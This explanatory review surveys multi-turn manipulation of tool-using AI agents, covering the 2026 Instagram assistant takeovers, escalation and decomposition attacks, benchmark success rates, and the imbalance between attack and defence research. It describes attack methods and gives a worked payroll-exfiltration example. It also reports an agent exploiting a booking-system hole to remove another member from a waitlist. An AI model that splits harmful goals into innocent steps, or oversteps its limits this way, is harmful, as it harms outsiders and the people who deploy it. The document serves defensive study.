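# Defending AI agents against multi-turn manipulation, and why attack research outnumbers defence research

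## What is multi-turn manipulation of an agent?

Multi-turn manipulation means leading an AI agent to a harmful or forbidden action through several messages, none of which has to look harmful on its own. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, for example to open files, run commands in a terminal, browse the web, query a database or send a payment. Agents built on current models usually refuse a plainly criminal request, but some carry out the same request when it arrives in pieces. Researchers have responded with warnings in the agent's instructions, monitors that read the whole conversation, probes of the model's internal state, further training, and limits on what the tools will do. There seems to be much more research on attacks than on defences. Ayush Tarun, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL who studies such attacks, says in EPFL's *How attackers persuade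 AI agents to break the rules* that efforts to expose vulnerabilities are "much larger in number" than those showing practical defences.

### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant for access. Meta, which owns Instagram, had launched the assistant in March, promising "reliable, action-oriented help" (quoted in Financial Express' *Was Obama's Instagram account hacked?*). According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the assistant could send a password reset link to a user who had lost access. But because of a bug in a separate piece of code, the system did not properly check whether the email address in the request matched the one on the account. The link could therefore go to a stranger, who could set a new password and log in unless the owner had turned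 on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

A filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people as affected. That figure is uncertain. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports it as a minimum, while Meta describes its count for Nebraska as an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have made some of the resets themselves.

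Meta does not say how many messages an attacker needed. The best public evidence is a clip that hackers circulated. Financial Express describes the attacker sending two messages, a request and then a code, before the assistant offers the password change. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes a similar video and calls the exploit "remarkably simple". The clip shows only one takeover, and others may have needed more messages.

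The case only just fits the definition, because the attacker asked for the forbidden action in the first request, with no build-up. Sources also disagree over whether the assistant failed. EPFL presents the case as social engineering, and a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security compares it to the way fraudsters talk human support staff into opening accounts. Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay elsewhere. Both descriptions can be right. Locked-out owners honestly make the same request every day, so the text contained little reason for the assistant to refuse, and the software behind it did not make the check that would have told owner and thief apart. Two-factor authentication did hold, because nothing the attackers said to the assistant changed what the login page required. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts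 by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the attackers bypassed it, but Meta's letter contradicts this, and according to Krebs on Security the hackers themselves said that their method failed on accounts that had it.

### Turns, tool calls and trajectories

A turn is one user message and the agent's full response to it, which may include many tool calls. A tool call is a structured instruction that the model writes and the surrounding software executes, such as a command to email an attachment to a named recipient. The software returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. The trajectory is the complete, ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in a session.

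Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark of attacks on chatbots, write the model's reply at turn *t* as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

where q_t is the user's current message and H_{t−1} is the history of all earlier messages and replies. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, test agents, and their version of the history also contains every tool call and its output. An agent's fifth reply therefore depends on a good deal more than the fifth message. This dependence lets a user write "now send it to her" and get the right file to the right person. It also gives an attacker somewhere to put the part of a request that would look bad if it all stood in one sentence.

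What an agent writes may not match what it has done. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent reports a booking at the end of the session, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, an agent that is being misused may apologise and decline in its last message after its tools have already done the damage, or it may report a crime that it tried but failed to commit.

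### Who is doing the manipulating

Three quite different situations go under this heading, and a defence that works in one may be useless in another.

The user may be the attacker. For example, someone with ordinary access to a general-purpose agent might want help with a fraud and hide that purpose. Talokar and colleagues simulate this situation. Checking identity or permission achieves little, because the user is formally entitled to give the agent orders and the harm falls on outsiders, so the defence has to detect what the requests are for.

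In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool result, and the agent treats them as commands. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that this can happen mid-session without any turn from the attacker. The defender can check the agent's actions against the user's request. If the user asked for a summary and the agent begins to send files, something has gone wrong. This check doesn't work against a malicious user, because the user's request is the problem.

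A customer can also talk a company's agent into breaking the company's rules, as in the Instagram case. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a simulation of agents at work among people, gives a medical example in which an agent prescribes a controlled drug to a patient without verification. The requested action is usually legitimate for some people, since an account's owner may reset its password and some patients should get the drug. A defender can therefore learn little from the wording of the request, but ordinary software can often check the deciding facts (who is asking, whether the conditions hold) without consulting the model. The Decoder relays the security profession's old name for this problem, the "confused deputy", meaning a program induced to use privileges that the person instructing it lacks.

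These situations can be hard to tell apart in practice. In the experiment *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that both their owners and strangers could reach over Discord and email. A stranger's email to such an agent is both content it reads and a message from someone talking to it.

Agents can fail seriously even when nobody is attacking or misleading them. Zhou and colleagues include benign users whose vague instructions lead an agent into trouble. EPFL describes an Australian's personal agent that was told to get a place in a full gym class, found a security hole in the booking system and removed another member from the waiting list.

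### Gradual escalation and decomposition

Gradual escalation moves a conversation in small steps from harmless requests to harmful ones. The pattern's best-known name, Crescendo, comes from a 2024 paper by Russinovich and colleagues. That paper is the origin of the idea but not evidence about agents, because it targeted chatbots without tools, as Zhou and colleagues note in their comparison of test frameworks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the approach works because, by the time the request becomes explicit, the model may have accepted part of the framing or written text that makes a refusal less likely.

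Decomposition splits a harmful goal into steps that are each permissible. STING, the automated test system of Talokar and colleagues, uses decomposition. One model plans the attack in phases under an innocent pretext, and a second model converses with the agent. After each reply, one judge checks whether the agent refused, and if it did not, another checks whether it finished the current phase. The attacking model then retries the phase or moves on to the next. STING is therefore an adaptive attacker, which means it changes its approach in response to the target's replies or to information about the defence.

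Escalation and decomposition leave different evidence for a defender. In escalation, the messages become more harmful as the conversation goes on, so the last one may look suspicious even to someone who reads nothing else. The increase can be hard to detect, though. When Sheta and colleagues ran Crescendo against a small chatbot, their detector scored the successful conversations no higher than ordinary ones. In pure decomposition, each step would look acceptable on its own, and the harm exists only in the combination. Attackers can also combine the two patterns.

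### What tools change

A chatbot produces text, which a filter can in principle check before the user sees it. An agent also acts while producing its response. Sheta and colleagues observe that one response can set off irreversible actions, such as running code, writing files or calling outside services, before any check on the finished response can intervene. Reviewing the transcript later may explain what happened, but it cannot prevent those actions.

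Meta's clean-up shows the asymmetry. Meta discovered the problem more than six weeks after the date in the Maine filing. That day, it disabled the assistant and cancelled every unused reset link that had come through the faulty route. For accounts that strangers had already entered, the company could force a fresh login and ask the owners to reset their passwords, but it could not undo the exposure of any private messages the intruders had read.

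Tools also help the defender, because a tool call has to specify its recipient, file or amount, while a harmful intention in prose is vague. Software can check those values against a rule before executing the call, and permission systems are built on such checks.

### Why checking each message fails

Many guardrails (separate checks that can block or flag messages, replies or tool calls) give each message a risk score and block those above a threshold. In an invented example, a company's office agent can read files, edit folders and send email, and the company forbids sending salary data outside the firm. The guardrail scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.5.

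| Turn | What the user asks for | Risk score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find last month's payroll file | 0.2 |
| 2 | Make a table of names and salaries from it | 0.2 |
| 3 | Save the table in the project folder | 0.2 |
| 4 | Draft a progress email to an outside contractor | 0.2 |
| 5 | Attach the contents of the project folder and send | 0.2 |

The highest score is 0.2, so the guardrail never fires, and by the end of turn 5 the salary data has left the firm. Each of the five scores is correct, because people in a payroll office make every one of these requests in a normal week.

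Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would stop the leak, but it would also block most of the office's work. Combining the scores across turns would catch the attack too, but it would also flag harmless conversations. If each score is the probability that its message belongs to an attack, and the messages are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The running figure passes 0.5 at turn 4, before the email goes out, but it would do the same in any harmless conversation with four messages of this kind. The combined score measures how long the user has been doing mildly sensitive work. The sign of an attack is that the folder in turn 5 contains the table from turn 2, and that connection can't be recovered from the scores.

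A guardrail therefore has to examine the trajectory before the tool call in turn 5 executes. Giving an existing detector more history does not necessarily help. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector built for single prompts. On their main test model, with real conversations as the harmless cases, it did worse with the whole history than with one message at a time. They attribute this to the harmless turns diluting the signal.

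### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that a study counts as successful. It depends heavily on how the study defines an attempt and a success. Talokar and colleagues allow up to ten attack plans per task, with up to ten turns each, and record a success if any one plan runs to completion. If each plan independently had a 10% chance of working, the same agent would show a success rate of 10% with one plan per task and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten. Zhang and colleagues compared five published attacks and found that equalising their budgets and changing the judge both altered the attacks' ranking.

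The choice of which runs to count can matter as much. Sheta and colleagues report that Crescendo succeeded on 149 of 200 objectives, or 74.5%. The other 51 runs stopped early because the attacking model's prompt grew too long for the system, so the success rate among completed runs was 100%.

Evaluating an attack on an agent also means checking whether the agent did anything harmful. Talokar and colleagues count an attack as successful when a judge model decides that every phase of the attacker's plan is complete. They also report a graded score from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of malicious agent tasks. Its hand-written checks test whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, with suitable arguments and the expected effect. An attack can complete every phase of a weak plan and still score low on these checks.

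An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluations of a defence should also report benign completion, the share of harmless tasks that the agent still completes with the defence on. Some studies record only whether the agent refused them, which is a more lenient test because an agent can accept a task and then do it badly.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that a defence flags as attacks. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If a service had 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of them attacks, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 999 false alarms a day and at most 100 true ones. Someone would have to review them all or let the monitor block those conversations without review. The rate also depends on which harmless conversations a study uses. Sheta and colleagues set their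 detector's threshold using machine-written chats about subjects like cooking and travel, and it then flagged more than 90% of the harmless conversations from real users' logs.

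## How often do multi-turn attacks on agents succeed?

In each of the three main tests that gave agents tools, the agents did more harmful work over several turns than after a single request. The increase ranged from a few points for one model to a doubling for others. Some of it comes from giving the attacker more attempts.

### Tests on agents with tools

Talokar and colleagues ran STING, their automated attacker, on 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm. Each behaviour has four wordings, which vary in detail and in whether they name the tools to use, for a total of 176 prompts. For comparison, they gave each agent the original prompt as a single request. They also adapted X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots, to the same tools. The table shows average AgentHarm scores out of 100, where a higher score means the agent did more of the harmful task.

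| Model behind the agent | One request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

With ten plans, three of the five scores roughly doubled. GPT-5.1 rose by about ten points. Gemini 3 Flash rose by only five, which could be due to the margins of error of about six points on each score. Qwen3-Next was the most extreme case, reaching 72.7 on harmful tasks, so it carried them out almost as competently as AgentHarm's harmless tasks, on which it scores 79.2.

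X-Teaming did worse than the single request against all five agents. Using several turns is therefore not enough to make an attack more effective, and an attack that steers a chatbot towards harmful text may never get an agent to use its tools. Language mattered less than earlier work on chatbots suggests. Across seven languages and three models, Talokar and colleagues found no consistent rise in success for languages with little training data, such as Urdu and Telugu.

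The comparison favours STING in one respect, because its score is the best from up to ten conversations, while the single request is tried only once.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, avoid that imbalance by giving each task one prepared sequence of messages. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, has 365 harmful tasks for agents that use a browser, a terminal, a file system, a PostgreSQL database or the note-keeping service Notion. A language model rewrote each task as a sequence of two to seven turns, 3.19 on average, following a taxonomy with three dimensions:

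- The format is either *addition*, which leaves the harmful task whole but hides it behind an extra layer, or *decomposition*, which splits it up.
- The method says how this happens. Addition either gives the harmful thing a new name or stores it inside something else for later use. Decomposition either joins the pieces explicitly at the end or runs them in order and lets their effects build up.
- The target is either data files or the state of the system in which the agent works.

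The benchmark has eight subcategories, which combine two formats, two methods for each format, and two targets. Addition, which tests concealment, accounts for 69.6% of the sequences, and less than a third of them test splitting a goal into smaller steps.

The attack success rate rose for all six models, by an average of 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest rise, from 44.7% to about 72%. GPT-5.2's rate rose by 14.2 points to 51%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by only 8.8 points, but it ended at 88.6%, so it had little room to rise further. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that agents are most vulnerable to attacks through the state of the system. The evidence is weak, because success rates for the four combinations of format and target all fall between 67.9% and 73.7%, and the two combinations that work through system state rank first and third.

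STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) is a purer case of decomposition. Its attacks are chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last must look harmless. In the paper's example, three ordinary-looking requests to tidy up storage end by destroying the only copy of a document. A separate model first ran each chain in a simulated environment to check that it worked. The researchers then tested the resulting 483 cases on eight agents. Mean success was 80.0% after the first live message and 91.2% after the third. Magistral, a small model that rarely refused but sometimes lacked the skill to finish, had the lowest final rate, at 77.8%.

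These very high rates depend on a set-up that favours the attacker. The researchers wrote the early turns, including the tool calls, and gave the agent a history in which it appeared to have already cooperated, so the agent itself produced only the last step. Li, He and colleagues argue that some real attackers could forge such a history. Their attacker also had full knowledge of the tools and data. When they moved to 32 tasks with real file and browser tools, and the attacker had to discover the contents for itself, success fell to 35.5%, compared with 12.5% for an attacker without prepared chains. With only 32 tasks, that gap is about seven successes.

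In all three tests, the attacker is the user. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds attacks by third parties, in a benchmark of 644 cases across 28 environments. Two of its five attack types resemble those above. In the other three, content that the agent reads shifts its objective gradually, adds a second task to the user's, or plants false entries in its long-term memory. For example, a shopping agent told to buy cheaply reads a series of product pages that each favour a certain brand. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current agents remain highly susceptible to such attacks, which is consistent with the results of the other three tests.

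### Models without tools

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the widest comparison of commercial models, tested 15 closed models without tools. Conley and Chang did the work for Cisco, a network equipment company with a commercial interest in the result because it also sells guardrails and other protection for AI applications. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the models together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The tests used base models, without the instructions and filters that a finished product would add.

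Success ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, gives the figures for individual models:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
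| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A single setting made a large difference to Grok 4.1 Fast. With reasoning switched on, its multi-turn rate was 44.8 points lower.

All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks. Conley and Chang reasonably treat this as a further reason not to infer one rate from the other, but the way attacks are counted may also contribute to the difference. The multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, and a conversation contains about 4.8 attacks on average. If those attacks succeeded independently, a rate of 7.9% would mean at least one success in about 33% of conversations (1 − 0.921^4.8), which is close to Nova 2 Lite's rate for single prompts. Attacks within one conversation are hardly independent, so the true share is probably lower. Still, the chance that a persistent attacker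 gets something useful out of a conversation is probably higher than 7.9%.

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) tested some models released since then, again without tools, by running X-Teaming for five turns on 159 harmful behaviours. The attack succeeded on 13.8% of them against GPT-5.6 Luna, 15.1% against Meta's Muse Glimmer, 23.9% against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 80.5% against the older Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models seem to resist better, but with five more turns and the best of three ways to continue, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna rose to 33.9%. The newest models in STING, MT-AgentRisk and STAC date from late 2025, so these three tests cannot show whether agents have improved in the same way.

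### What produces the rise?

When an attacker sends many messages instead of one, the agent's history grows, and the attacker gets more attempts and can adapt to the agent's replies.

MT-AgentRisk comes closest to isolating the effect of the conversation history, because each task gets one prepared sequence that the attacker cannot change partway through. The average rise of 16 points must therefore come from hiding or spreading the task. Li, Yu and colleagues also lengthened 70 of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to as many as ten turns, either by splitting the task more finely or by inserting unrelated chores between the original turns. Both methods raised the success rate, and finer splitting raised it more. Because the chores were not part of the attack, a longer and more distracting session seems to make an agent easier to misuse even when the harmful steps stay the same.

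STAC gives similar but less clear evidence. When Li, He and colleagues removed the invented history and sent only the last request, success fell from 95.1% to 72.8% on 390 cases. They attribute the whole difference to the history, but the full attack also had up to three live messages, while the stripped version had one. Over all 483 cases, success against GPT-4.1 rose from 87.4% after the first live message to 93.4% after the third, so retries may explain roughly a quarter of the gap. The last request alone still succeeded in most cases, presumably because many of these requests look harmless without the history.

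To measure the effect of more attempts, Talokar and colleagues borrow from survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before it fails. They define Dis(s) as the probability that at least one of the first *s* plans succeeds, and add up its values:

RMJD(10) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

RMJD stands for restricted mean jailbreak discovery, and a higher value means that attacks succeed earlier or more often. With a limit of ten plans per task, an agent that gives way to the first plan on half of all tasks and never on the rest has an RMJD of 10 × 0.5 = 5. An agent that gives way on half of the tasks but only at the tenth plan has an RMJD of 0.5. Both have an attack success rate of 50%, although each success against the second agent takes ten plans instead of one. In tests, halving the number of plans lowered STING's AgentHarm scores by only 9.4% on average, so most of the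 score comes from the first five plans.

Other attacks depend much more on repeated attempts. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues first allowed each chatbot attack up to 50 interactions with the target and then ten, with limits on retries. Against GPT-4o, ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, so much of its apparent strength came from having more interactions and retries, which let it start again with a different storyline. Crescendo's success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%.

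The best evidence for adaptation comes from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark that sets models against each other in 21 scenarios, such as one where the defender must keep a password secret. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees how its earlier attempts fared, while the defender starts a fresh session every round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude, 0% against GPT and 1.0% against Gemini. By round 15 the figures had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and were still rising. Because the defenders had no memory of earlier rounds, accumulated context on their side cannot explain the increase.

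Jain and colleagues also tested whether attackers benefit from adapting or only from repeated attempts. On three scenarios, they let some attackers see their past attempts and the replies, and withheld this record from others. Both groups had 15 attempts per contest. Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. What the attackers learn also seems to be specific to the target. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences unchanged, they worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model but in only 11.8% on a different model. Chance also plays a part, since about a third of the replays on the same model failed.

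Memory helped the defenders, cutting the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% when defenders could see the earlier rounds, with 54 contests in each condition. This seems to contradict the MT-AgentRisk result, where a longer history hurt safety. The results probably differ because failed manipulation in the history is evidence of an attacker, while four ordinary chores make the user look ordinary. Context can therefore help or harm safety depending on what it contains, and it is most useful to attackers who never trigger a refusal.

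Wei and colleagues question how much of the history a chatbot attack needs once the attacker has found the right words. They took successful attacks, removed messages from the beginning and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original result:

H = min{k : ṽ_k ≥ v − ε}

Here *v* is the original attack's score, ṽ_k is the score with only the last *k* messages, and ε is a small tolerance. In attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged 50 to 60% of the full length. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. Attacks that failed at first also did better when they continued from a shortened history than from the complete one.

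Part of what looks like gradual persuasion is therefore a search for a message that would have worked without the earlier turns. Wei and colleagues caution that the attacker may have needed the discarded turns to find the later ones. The result may also carry over poorly to agents, whose early turns can change files and accounts. In the payroll example, removing the turn that created the salary table would leave nothing to send. Attacks built from tool calls often need the earlier turns to work, while adaptation and repeated attempts probably matter more for attacks on what a model will say.

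### What counts as success

The studies apply the word "success" to quite different events.

| Test | What the attacker faces | When an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| STING, by Talokar and colleagues | An agent with simulated tools | A judge model finds every phase of one plan complete, in any of up to ten plans |
| MT-AgentRisk, by Li, Yu and colleagues | An agent with working tools | A judge model finds the harmful task complete after one prepared sequence |
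| STAC, by Li, He and colleagues | An agent with a ready-made history, mostly in simulation | A judge model finds the final goal fully achieved within three live messages |
| AgentLAB, by Jiang and colleagues | An agent with tools, attacked by its user or a third party | An evaluator finds that the agent's actions accomplish the malicious task |
| Cisco's test, by Conley and Chang | A model without tools | One attack within a conversation reaches its aim |
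| Adaptive Adversaries, by Jain and colleagues | A model whose output describes actions that no tool executes | A fixed check finds a forbidden output in any of 15 rounds |
| MT-JailBench, by Zhang and colleagues | A chatbot | A judge model finds that the reply meets the harmful request |

Even within STING, the two measures can move in opposite directions. When the prompts named the tools, GPT-5.1's AgentHarm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7 while its attack success rate fell from 49.8% to 38.6%. Talokar and colleagues explain that some agents completed a phase from their own knowledge without calling a tool.

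Reported success rates also depend on how the judge decides whether an attack succeeded. On MT-JailBench, an attack called Foot-in-the-Door succeeded against GPT-4o 86.8% of the time according to its own judge, but 17.6% of the time when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. Li, Yu and colleagues found 93.5% agreement between their judge and human assessors, and Talokar and colleagues also had people check theirs. Li, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to generate the STAC attacks and to judge them, and left human validation to later work.

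A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent wasn't capable enough to carry out the task. In MT-AgentRisk, when an agent neither refused nor completed a task, the cause was technical 74% of the time. A more capable version of the same agent might have finished those tasks.

Success rates for the same agent can vary widely between tests. Multi-turn attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 72% of the time in MT-AgentRisk but only 26% to 32% of the time in STING, even though STING allowed ten plans and MT-AgentRisk one sequence. The two tests use different tasks. When the tasks were given as single requests, Claude completed 44.7% of those in MT-AgentRisk, while its average score on the AgentHarm tasks used in STING was 16.0. Results for the same attack method also vary between studies. X-Teaming scored between 2.2 and 27.0 against the five agents in the STING study, but Li, He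 and colleagues report a 61.5% success rate for their adaptation of it, as measured by X-Teaming's judge.

Comparisons within one test avoid most of this, but an average over its scenarios can still mislead. When Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with 60 contests per defender, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away the secret password in 30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three. In the other scenario, which used forged authority, Gemini gave in 26 times and Claude never did. Which model looks safer on average therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark includes.

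## How much more attack research than defence research is there?

In two reviews of agent security research, attack papers outnumber defence papers by between three and four to one. Across AI security as a whole, the gap is much smaller, and in some areas it disappears or reverses. None of these counts separates out multi-turn attacks on agents, so the ratio for that subject is unknown.

### Reviews of agent security

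The higher of the two ratios comes from Hossain, Hossain and Ansari's *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They searched six databases, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They labelled 47 papers as mainly about attacks, 12 as mainly about defences, and the other 26 as surveys or frameworks, which gives an attack-to-defence ratio of 47/12, or about 3.9.

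That figure depends on what counts as a defence paper. Elsewhere in the same review, Hossain and colleagues report 17 defence-focused studies, of which 12 detect attacks and five only limit the damage. Using 17 would lower the ratio to 2.8. In a third passage, they compare 52 attacks with 10 detection methods, a ratio of about five to one. They don't reconcile the three versions. With so few defence papers, relabelling a handful can change the ratio substantially.

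The labels are also hard to check. One reviewer assigned most of them, and a second independently labelled a sample of 15 papers. Hossain and colleagues report 98% agreement on whether a paper was about attack, defence or a framework. This can't be a simple share of the 15 papers, because a single disagreement would lower it to 93%. A representative sample of that size would also contain only about two defence papers, so the check is weak evidence that the defence labels, which matter most here, are accurate. Their overview of attack types also lists a paper on AI agents in electrical power engineering as a study of jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get past a model's safety training. This may be a numbering error in the references.

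Much of the collection does not directly address agents that misuse their tools. Only 10 of the 85 papers focus on tool-using agents. Four deal with weaknesses where an agent calls a tool or runs code, compared with 56 that deal with weaknesses at the agent's inputs, such as prompt injection.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) finds a similar balance among 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026. Of these, 38 are about attacks on single agents, 26 about attacks on groups of agents or on the software they depend on, and 18 about defences. The rest cover governance, benchmarks and earlier surveys. Chu doesn't calculate a ratio, but 64 attack papers to 18 defence papers is about 3.6 to one.

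The two reviews are only partly independent, because they searched several of the same databases over overlapping years. Chu's selection rules may also have affected the balance of attack and defence papers. Preprints from before 2025 needed at least 20 citations, while 26 later papers were included because they addressed little-studied areas. Chu also coded all the papers alone. Still, both reviews find a large gap, and even the lowest attack-to-defence ratio consistent with Hossain and colleagues' numbers is well above one.

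### AI security as a whole

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, instead counted the attack and defence papers cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are reviews that organise a fairly mature area of security research. Zhang classified the cited works by main contribution and excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant side. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24.

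This ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.4 to one. One review of certified robustness, a family of defences with mathematical guarantees, supplies 162 of the defence citations, and without it the ratio would be 1.9. Another review, of attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, supplies 172 of the attack citations. If only that review were left out, the ratio would be 1.1.

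Zhang also counted attack and defence papers in a set of ordinary surveys. The mean attack-to-defence ratio was 2.15 across the 15 surveys that yielded one, but averaging ratios tends to exaggerate the gap. If one survey cites two attack papers for every defence paper and another cites the reverse, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the mean is 1.25 even though the two sides are balanced. Adding up the papers in all 15 surveys gives 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, or 1.7 to one. Zhang lists no ratio for a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) that cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Including it would lower the combined ratio to 1.45.

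Four of the 15 surveys are about language models:

| Subject of the survey | Year | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attacks and defences | 2024 | 53 | 30 | 1.77 |
| Safeguards for language models | 2025 | 37 | 17 | 2.18 |
| Jailbreaking of leading chatbots | 2026 | 25 | 31 | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak attacks, defences and evaluation | 2026 | 41 | 8 | 5.13 |

The two surveys from 2026 cover nearly the same subject, yet one ratio is more than six times the other. The research can't differ that much within a year, so most of the difference must come from which papers each survey's authors chose to cite. Zhang acknowledges that such counts reflect how reviewers present a field and do not directly measure its output. The reviews by Hossain and colleagues and by Chu have an advantage because they at least began with a repeatable search.

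### Areas with as many defences as attacks

One of Zhang's 16 systematization papers, on guardrails against jailbreaks, cites 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers. Zhang points out that reviews citing more defence papers than attack papers are usually about a defence method, and that the most attack-heavy reviews each focus on a type of attack. The guardrail review therefore shows that there is substantial defence work, but not that defence papers outnumber attack papers on chatbots generally.

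A survey designed to cover both attacks and defences is a better test. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers research on robots and other physical systems controlled by large AI models. It includes 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to 15 August 2026.

This near-balance depends on counting work outside the survey's central subject. Liu and colleagues classify 50 of the attack records but only 36 of the defence records as core studies, which directly examine such a model in control of a physical system, a ratio of 1.4 to one. Another 22 defence records, compared with three attack records, come from neighbouring fields such as autonomous driving or describe methods that could transfer to robots. Some of the defences are also systems that detect when a robot has failed at its task, which is useful whether or not an attacker caused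 the failure.

The balance also varies with the part of the system under attack. Liu and colleagues count 15 attack records and eight defence records for instructions from the user, the route a malicious user would take. They count 29 attack records and 46 defence records for the interfaces through which the model acts, including code and tools. A record can appear in several of these categories. The counts suggest that researchers on physical agents have put more effort into checking actions before they happen than into judging what the user is asking for. It is unclear whether the same is true of software agents, because a robot may hit someone even if nobody attacks it, which gives its designers a separate reason to build safety checks.

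Liu and colleagues warn that paper counts measure research attention, not real-world risk. Zhang doesn't argue that there should be as much defence research as attack research. One good limit on what an agent may do could stop attacks from a dozen papers that a dozen weak detectors might all miss.

### Has the gap grown?

In Zhang's citation data, the numbers of attack and defence papers stayed fairly close until about 2015. Attack papers pulled ahead from 2016, with the largest single-year gap in 2021. The gap narrows after 2022, which Zhang attributes to citation lag. A review takes time to write and publish, so its bibliography contains few papers from the year or two before publication. Lag may also distort the ratio. If a defence usually appears some time after the attack it answers, a bibliography that stops early will miss a larger share of the defences than of the attacks.

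This matters a good deal for agents because the research is so new. Of the 85 papers Hossain and colleagues collected, 62 date from 2025, 21 from 2024 and two from 2023. The totals therefore mostly reflect one year, and Hossain and colleagues don't break down attacks and defences by year.

Liu and colleagues do give one for physical agents:

| Year | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
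| 2022 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8 |
| 2025 | 21 | 27 |
| 2026, to 15 August | 30 | 23 |

Defences outnumbered attacks in each year from 2023 to 2025, and attacks overtook them in 2026. We would expect the opposite if a young field began by finding weaknesses and then turned to repairing them. However, the numbers are small, and the last row covers less than eight months. Many of the defences also come from the neighbouring fields, which may have started earlier. The table doesn't support a forecast, but it shows no sign that defence research is catching up.

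### What is known about multi-turn attacks on agents

Chu's survey comes closest to separating multi-turn attacks from the rest, because it sorts papers by how long an attack takes. The first three classes cover attacks that do their harm within a single call to the model, within one session, or across sessions through the agent's stored memory. The fourth covers attacks planted in the model or its training data, and slow drift that has no single cause. Chu crosses these four classes with seven layers of an agent system, from the underlying model to the rules for its oversight, which gives a grid of 28 cells.

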